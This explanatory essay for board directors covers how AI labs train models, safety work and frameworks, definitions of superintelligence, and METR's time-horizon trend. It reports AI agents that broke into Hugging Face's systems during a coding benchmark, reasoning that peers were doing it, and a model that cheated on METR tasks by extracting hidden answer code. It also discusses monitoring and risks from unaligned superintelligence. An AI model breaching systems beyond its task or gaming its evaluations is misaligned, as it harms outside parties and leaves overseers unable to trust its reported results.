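# Superintelligence, and why a company board might worry that safety work is falling behind

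## What are the leading AI labs building, and what is safety work?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform humans at almost all intellectual work. A small number of companies are trying to build it. Those that train the most capable AI models are known in the field as the leading labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, described these companies as racing toward superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's most urgent goal is a nearer one, an automated AI researcher that would help solve the safety problems of later systems.

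Some researchers, including senior people at the labs, worry that efforts to make these systems safe are falling behind efforts to make them powerful. A board director at one of these labs has to judge whether they are right. To do that, the director needs to know something about how the systems are developed, because much of the difficulty of making them safe starts there.

### How a lab makes a model

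Every AI product is built around a model. Today's models are neural networks, which consist of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate an output from an input. In a language model, the input and output are text. The weights start as random numbers, and an automated process called training adjusts them.

The first stage is pre-training. The network processes a passage of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and moves on to the next passage. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands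 of specialised chips. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The training text includes proofs, contracts, computer programs and medical case notes, and a network has to learn a good deal about mathematics, law, programming and medicine to predict it well.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may write an answer, or it may write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The main technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, something scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can reflect human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and programming, it can come from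 an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests.

Automatic checks made reasoning models possible. Such a model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts, and training rewards the chains that end in correct results. Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023, in a research project named RLSlow. Developers can get better answers from a reasoning model by using more computing power when it runs. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement in AI to this and to post-training, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. People can also read the chain of thought. OpenAI has tried not to score the reasoning itself, on the theory that training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there.

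The last step is to let the model act. Developers use software called scaffolding to connect it to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The model receives a task and writes a command. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. A system that works through a task over many steps in this way is called an agent. This matters for safety because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can delete a file or send a message by mistake before anyone has a chance to stop it.

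A model that Anthropic released in September 2026 illustrates these stages. According to its system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic pre-trained it on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In post-training, Anthropic aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Paid workers helped by choosing between outputs and trying to provoke bad ones. Anthropic offers the model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with identical weights. Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted customers.

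### Grown more than designed

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. If the tipping goes wrong, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code and rewrite it. A language model's makers choose the training text, the size of the network and the scoring rules, but its behaviour comes from an enormous number of small adjustments that no person reviewed, so there is no such line to rewrite.

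Pachocki wrote that "AI is grown more than designed." Amodei credits nearly the same phrase to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where the grower sets the conditions but does not lay out the structure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spoke of growing when VandeHei and Allen asked him how these systems are made. Competitors and an outside safety researcher rarely describe a product in the same terms, and none of them gains anything obvious by admitting that AI is grown.

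Labs have more control over a model than a gardener has over a tomato. They can score its behaviour over and over, and Pachocki considers this sort of training very effective in the average case. They can also forecast some things. OpenAI built its strategy on the observation, which Pachocki dates to around 2017, that more computing power brings consistent gains. But they cannot inspect the finished weights and work out how the model will behave in a situation that nobody has tried. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments and adds that "we are sometimes surprised by their results."

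So the labs mostly find out by giving the model a task and watching what it does. These tests cover the situations the testers thought of, and an incident in July 2026 fell outside them. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI gave agents a coding benchmark to solve, and the agents instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. No programmer had written a rule that made them do this. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that the break-in was outside the task's intended scope, then gave reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it."

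Instead of testing a model's behaviour, interpretability researchers look inside it and try to work out what the numbers in its network are doing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likens their approach to neuroscience, whereas testing with prompts is closer to behavioural psychology. They have made discoveries, but the work is slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method for tracing a model's computation captured only a fraction of it, even for short and simple prompts, and that a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Agents now process far more text than that in a single task. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that checking models for misalignment "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, perhaps ones from interpretability.

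### Capability work and safety work

Capability work makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety work aims to keep them from causing serious harm. OpenAI's RLSlow project is clearly capability work, since its purpose was to get models to solve harder problems. A clear example of safety work is Anthropic's use of classifiers, which are separate programs that check exchanges between users and its models in real time and block help with, for instance, biological weapons. These classifiers don't make the models more capable, and they will occasionally block a legitimate biologist's request.

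Plenty of work improves both capability and safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers from the model, and training moves the model toward the kind of answer they prefer. The same comparisons make the model more useful, because people prefer answers that address the question, and better behaved, because people also tend to prefer answers that are honest and not abusive. Pachocki describes the technique as key to training the early AI assistants and cites it as evidence that progress in alignment has generally been linked to progress in AI overall.

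This overlap makes it hard to know how much a lab spends on safety, because managers can honestly put the same project under either heading. Pachocki draws a distinction that helps somewhat. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal that someone has set for it. Value alignment is whether it holds to good principles when instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. Customers notice failures of goal alignment straight away, so a lab has commercial reasons to fix them. Pachocki has value alignment in mind when writing about the field's long-term importance, but a product can sell well for years without much of it. A director who hears that alignment has improved might reasonably ask whether this means goal alignment or value alignment.

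Safety work has four main parts, including alignment and monitoring. Alignment means trying to get a system to pursue what its makers and users intend, even in situations that training did not cover. Monitoring means watching systems as they run and stopping them where necessary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated review of the company's internal use of its models, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments that limit what an agent can reach.

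Testing for dangerous capabilities assesses what a model could do if people misused it, or if it acted against its makers' intentions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists try to plan chemical and biological attacks with the model's help and then score how much it had contributed. Such testing still relies on judgement. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and scored it zero.

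The remaining part is security, which protects the model from theft and tampering. The model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the lab's classifiers or monitoring. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), labs use several of these protections at once, a strategy called defence in depth, because they expect each one to fail some of the time.

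### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Most frameworks use if-then rules. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the lab must have certain protections in place before it releases the model or continues development. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

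The twelve frameworks differ in what they cover. All include safeguards on deployment and eleven cover the security of model weights, but METR found that only nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

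Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses that line, so it treated the model as if it did and applied the matching protections: classifiers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and measures against theft of the model's weights. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, requires that a model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

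Earlier versions of the same policy committed Anthropic to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since the third version, which took effect in February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. For a board, this means that a lab can meet every commitment in its framework while the overall danger stays high.

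### The board and the worry

A board of directors oversees a company without running it. Management, under the chief executive, hires the researchers, buys the chips and decides what to train. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and is responsible for making sure management controls the company's risks. Most directors have other jobs and learn about the company largely from the managers they oversee. METR lists boards among the bodies that might check whether a lab follows its own framework, which assumes that directors can tell whether the lab is following it.

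What such a director might worry about comes down to three claims, and the worry needs all of them.

Superintelligence may come soon. Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is already passing human ability "in domain after domain." If superintelligence arrives several decades later than they suggest, safety researchers have time to catch up.

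An unaligned superintelligence may be dangerous because people would have trouble correcting a system that pursued goals they had not intended and was better than them at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. How likely alignment is to fail is a separate question. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and that the right choices can make the risks very small. If advanced systems turned out to be easy to correct whatever their goals, imperfect alignment would be mainly a product quality problem.

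Safety work may not be ready in time. Pachocki thinks "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Executives have an interest in making their technology sound formidable, so a statement like that is weak evidence on its own. It counts for more when a company gives something up because of it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development.

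## What counts as superintelligence?

Whether superintelligence is near depends partly on what counts as superintelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea under an earlier name, an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." He pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines.

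The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the modern term. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) applied it to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field." Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. The best-known definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect far above "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest." *AI as IA* (2025) quotes this definition and notes that people usually explain superintelligence as more of the same general intelligence that humans have.

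Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. It doesn't have to be conscious, so someone certain that machines will never feel anything can still accept that a machine might plan better than any living general.

It is less clear whom the machine has to beat. Good compared it with the cleverest person, and Bostrom compared it in 1998 with the best human brains, but "humans" in the 2014 version could mean the best or the average. Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom's argument, quotes another wording, in which the machine outperforms the best current minds "across many very general cognitive domains," and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks explains that the definition has to include many domains because computers have long beaten people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess.

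### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does roughly the full range of intellectual work at about human level. Superintelligence is far more capable than that. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), and even those who distinguish them define AGI differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reserves the term for AI at least as good as the most competent people at most such tasks. An AI that did every office job about as well as an average employee would be AGI by the first definition but fall far short of the second. Two forecasters who agree on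 every fact about the technology can therefore still differ by years about when AGI will arrive.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly than Good did. They require it to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, roughly the effort of an entire research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would have to do reliably better in perhaps a tenth of the time.

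The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. The comparison needs some such limit, even if this one sounds arbitrary, because experts who could use any technology could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer, and no machine would ever count as better than people. The report also considers another test, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its results. It rejects this test partly because the bar might be much higher, and partly because the test suggests that people would be obsolete, when someone would still have to direct the system toward results that people find worthwhile.

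Many possible systems would be more capable than the median person but less capable than a whole research field. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system that matched human experts in every subject, without exceeding any of them, would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence, because no human is an expert in everything. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because today's models already are. AGI is therefore unlikely to be much like an ordinary colleague.

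### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo, defines one of them as a system that has the same abilities as an ordinary human mind but works far more quickly. An AI lawyer that thought a thousand times faster than a person would get through a 2,000-hour working year in two hours. In principle, the speedup could be large, since electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter in Bostrom's book. The rest of the world would not speed up, so waiting for a witness to return a phone call would feel extremely long to the lawyer.

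A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. An example would be several million AI engineers, each no better than a good human one, who divide up the design of a new power grid. Such a group improves if it gains members or organises itself better. It does best on work that splits into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives looking up a fact on the internet as an example of work that doesn't split well. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one.

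The last form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and, as Pablo and Leo write in *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent." It is hard to give an example of a thought that no human could have, so Bostrom uses an analogy with other animals. A troop of chimpanzees would not prove a theorem in geometry, however large the troop or however long it had. In the same way, a quality superintelligence might easily solve a problem that all of humanity could not.

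*Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms of superintelligence to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom thinks the differences between the forms matter mostly in the short run, because any of them could eventually develop the other two. This seems likely enough for speed and numbers. It is less obvious that a mind that is only faster could design a qualitatively better one, since that assumes human-style thinking, given enough time, is enough to work out how.

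For AI, the first two forms are largely a matter of buying computers. Faster chips speed a system up, and more chips run more copies of it. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy can include everything the original has learned, whereas a human expert takes decades to produce and can't be duplicated. Once an AI system does a job at human level, a very fast version and a very large number of copies may follow soon after. The quality form depends instead on further scientific progress.

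### Testing the definition on hard cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, ranks ability at a single task on a five-level scale in *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2016. A subhuman system does worse than most people. A par-human system does about as well as most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses. A weakly superhuman system does better than everyone most of the time, and a strongly superhuman system does better than everyone by a significant margin. An optimal system does the task as well as possible. Yudkowsky counts a system as superintelligent if it is strongly superhuman or optimal at every kind of thinking.

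The optimal level is there because of games like tic-tac-toe, where any careful player can force a draw, so even the most intelligent being imaginable could not beat a careful child. Superintelligence has limits of this sort everywhere. Genewein and colleagues stress that it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and that physics and the theory of computation would constrain it as they do everything else. Yudkowsky warns, though, that in a real game it badly wanted to win, a superintelligence might sabotage its opponent.

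A chess engine is strongly superhuman at chess but can't do anything else, so it is too narrow to count as a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues exclude two much more sophisticated systems for the same reason: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A chess engine would be what Bostrom sometimes calls a "domain-specific" superintelligence, but "superintelligence" on its own implies general ability.

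A large corporation is harder to classify. It can design an airliner, which no individual can. But Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community in 1998, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point with shoplifting. If someone steals chewing gum from a large chain store, an employee may step in, but no faster than any other person would. The company applied its collective intelligence earlier, over months or years, when it hired staff and developed procedures. A corporation has broad and powerful abilities, but it is slow, and it is only as good at any particular insight as the best person working on it. Under the DeepMind definition, a superintelligence has to outperform a large corporation.

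A million identical copies of one human-level AI expert, say a chemist, would not be a superintelligence, though they could easily match the working hours of DeepMind's imaginary research field. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 working years, and a million copies at ordinary human speed would need less than four months for that. But if they all remained chemists, they would be no use on a question of contract law, and even in chemistry they might all overlook the same thing. *Superintelligence 5* notes that human groups often gain from the variety of their members' knowledge and approaches, which a million identical minds lack. However, Genewein and colleagues expect that developers could train one instance in a new specialty and then run as many copies of that specialist as they had work for. A million copies retrained across a few thousand professions, and well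 organised, might be a collective superintelligence.

The hardest case is the best models of late 2026, which have proved famous open conjectures and still make mistakes that a child might notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, examined such mistakes using 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge, written in 136 groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave the questions to 18 models, several times each.

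On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires four correct answers in a row to each of the four variants, sixteen in all. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped little with this. When the researchers switched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions and by 3 points on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions on visual tasks that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

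The exam doesn't establish that the models are still below human level at seeing. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the scores exaggerate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. Four people tried the original question in each group, and 90.8% of their individual answers were right, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four got right. The best models scored higher than that on a single try. Nobody checked whether a person would get sixteen out of sixteen.

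The exam gives better evidence that different things are hard for models and for people. In a larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%, and best on vision, at 84%. The models did best on mathematics and rule-following and worst on vision. People also made absurd mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

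By Bostrom's definition, these models are not superintelligent, because they don't greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. The weaknesses in original ideas and strategic judgement that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 are probably a more important reason than errors in counting mugs, because they matter much more for running a company or a war. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes another category, the philosopher Susan Schneider's "savant" AI, which is superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. The models don't fit this category well either, because a system that can write software, draft contracts and prove theorems is hardly restricted.

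### Is there a single scale?

All these definitions treat intelligence as a quantity, like height. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it is one. Researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence. They use benchmarks to measure many separate abilities, and any overall ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. Some reject this approach, including the AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord cites. He thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so a model that needed the whole internet to learn chess would be less intelligent than a child who learned it in a week.

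Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks another problem gets too little attention. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranks. In chess, for example, each player can be given a strength, such that a player with three times another's strength has three-to-one odds of winning. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. If a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating rises in a straight line while its strength grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Both descriptions are correct and neither is obviously the natural one, so whether the program's progress is steady or explosive depends on the choice of scale.

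*Humanity's First Exam* has the same problem on a small scale. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the sixteen-try measure. A manager could accurately cite the first gap to tell the board that Claude had nearly caught up, or the second to say it had fallen well behind.

The time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, is based on how long a task would take a skilled person. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that the system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

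These are good reasons to distrust any single number for how close AI is to superintelligence, but they are weaker objections to the concept itself. A system that greatly outperforms people at every kind of thinking comes out ahead however each kind is weighted, just as an athlete who wins all ten events wins the decathlon under any scoring rule. The weighting matters for systems that outperform people at some kinds of thinking but not others, which includes every AI so far. Bostrom's "virtually all" also leaves a little room for disagreement, since someone has to decide which exceptions are minor.

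Genewein and colleagues defend the single scale more directly. They borrow a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across every task a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. The score shows that a single scale of general intelligence is at least coherent. But it is not much use for measurement, and they don't apply it literally to real systems. It also averages over a vast number of tasks that no person will ever care about.

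Other critics accept that AI may exceed people but reject generality as the goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that humans are not truly general themselves, so matching them is a poor definition of general intelligence. It proposes aiming instead for AI that specialises and can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. This is a reasonable objection to the term AGI, but it offers little comfort to someone worried about superintelligence, because a system that could learn to beat people at anything important would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition.

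### How much does the threshold matter?

The exact point where superintelligence begins may not matter much. Pachocki argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, and that "it just needs to surpass enough of them." The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face needed to be good at breaking into computers, but not at unrelated tasks such as counting coffee mugs. AI research may be enough by itself too, for the reason Good gave in 1965. Pachocki adds that as AI surpasses people in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is, so the threshold might be difficult to recognise even after a system has crossed it.

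This seems right about danger, and safety frameworks such as Anthropic's already reflect it. Their thresholds refer to particular abilities, which a lab can test for without settling what intelligence is. A director who starts worrying only when a system qualifies as superintelligent has probably started too late.

The threshold still has some use. As long as people are clearly better than an AI system at something important, such as judging strategy or spotting a plan that makes no sense, they have a way to catch its mistakes, and the system may depend on them to get things done. People would have almost no such advantage over a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Safeguards that rely on this advantage would stop working before AI systems reached that level, possibly one at a time.

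### Names, slogans and an executive order

Companies and governments also use the word in ways that have little to do with any of these definitions. ADM+S's *What is AI superintelligence?* recounts that in 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days." If "a few" means two to five, that is between five and fourteen years, but nobody can judge whether the forecast came true without knowing which definition he had in mind. The same article describes how Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, raised a billion dollars for a start-up that uses the phrase "safe superintelligence" to describe its goal.

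Microsoft has promoted "Humanist Superintelligence," meaning AI that goes far beyond human performance but stays in the service of people. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Altman increasingly prefers to call OpenAI's goal superintelligence rather than AGI, the company's earlier term. The paper suggests that the choice of term has become less a metaphysical question than one about "the project management and roadmap of a specific product." Opponents have adopted the word too. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from late 2025, called for a prohibition, whereas the organisation behind it had earlier asked for a pause.

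The US government's usage is the most confusing. An executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. A federal notice about Super Intelligence may therefore concern a program that sorts job applications, and a board that receives one should check which systems it covers before concluding anything about how advanced they are.

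## How fast are AI systems improving, and why?

Much of the case for expecting superintelligence soon comes from a METR chart of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. The forecasting group AI Futures Project called the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The line on the chart has risen steeply since 2019. Its implications for superintelligence depend on what the tasks are like and how far ahead anyone can safely extend the line.

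### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they finish.

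METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An agent then tries each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

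p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because a task of that length gives p = 1/2. b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures posted on the forum LessWrong (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025). Fitting the curve to those two points puts b at about 0.8 and gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its results on individual tasks were more consistent than such probabilities suggest. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

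### From two seconds to twelve hours

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, in February 2026.

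METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The pace has picked up in recent years, though estimates differ on how much. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) calculates doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's current fit for the period after 2023 is about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Its co-authors include Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

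More recent models exceed the range that the test can reliably measure. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. For example, on one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

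In November, METR released an updated chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the announcement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's research abilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure."

### Extending the line

The wait until AI can manage a task that takes a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours, is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. Twelve hours in February 2026 is a reasonable starting point, though the best models have probably passed it since. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. That is about 27 months at seven months per doubling, and just over 11 months at three. A task of one working year, about 2,000 hours, needs 7.4 doublings.

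| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 129 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 3 months | January 2027 | December 2027 |

All three rows use the same data point and method, but they differ by 15 months for one-month tasks and by about two and a half years for one-year tasks. The starting point is also uncertain. Cotra's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, which adds 11 months of uncertainty on the fastest trend and 25 months on the slowest.

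Even people who accept the fast trend tend to forecast less progress than it implies. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that AI will complete tasks that involve several months of work by mid-2028. A strict three-month doubling from 12 hours would give nearly four years of work by then, so their forecast is closer to the 129-day row.

The past trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons were less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size is only about 1.2 doublings, so it matters less than the choice of which trend to extend.

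The chart's evidence is much weaker for longer tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January 2026 suite, and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where most of the chart's 2025 progress took place. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

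Doublings also don't all represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the chart shows both as a tenfold gain. A model could make the first gain quickly without having improved much. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off, or rises more steeply, between tasks that take a day and tasks that take a year.

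### Other tests point the same way

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. In the third version, an agent must work out how an unfamiliar environment operates. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, which shows that a score depends partly on the software around the model.

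Mathematics provides evidence of AI progress that does not depend on how long tasks take people. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four.

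These results make it hard to argue that AI progress has stalled. But they are less independent of METR's chart than they look, because they also come from tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR (2026) made the same restriction when it called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks."

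### Computing power and better algorithms

A lab can improve its models by using more computing power or by getting more out of the computing power it has.

Sales of AI computing power are still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, compared with roughly six times in 2023. Labs use the chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers, so the computing power used to train any one model may grow at a different rate.

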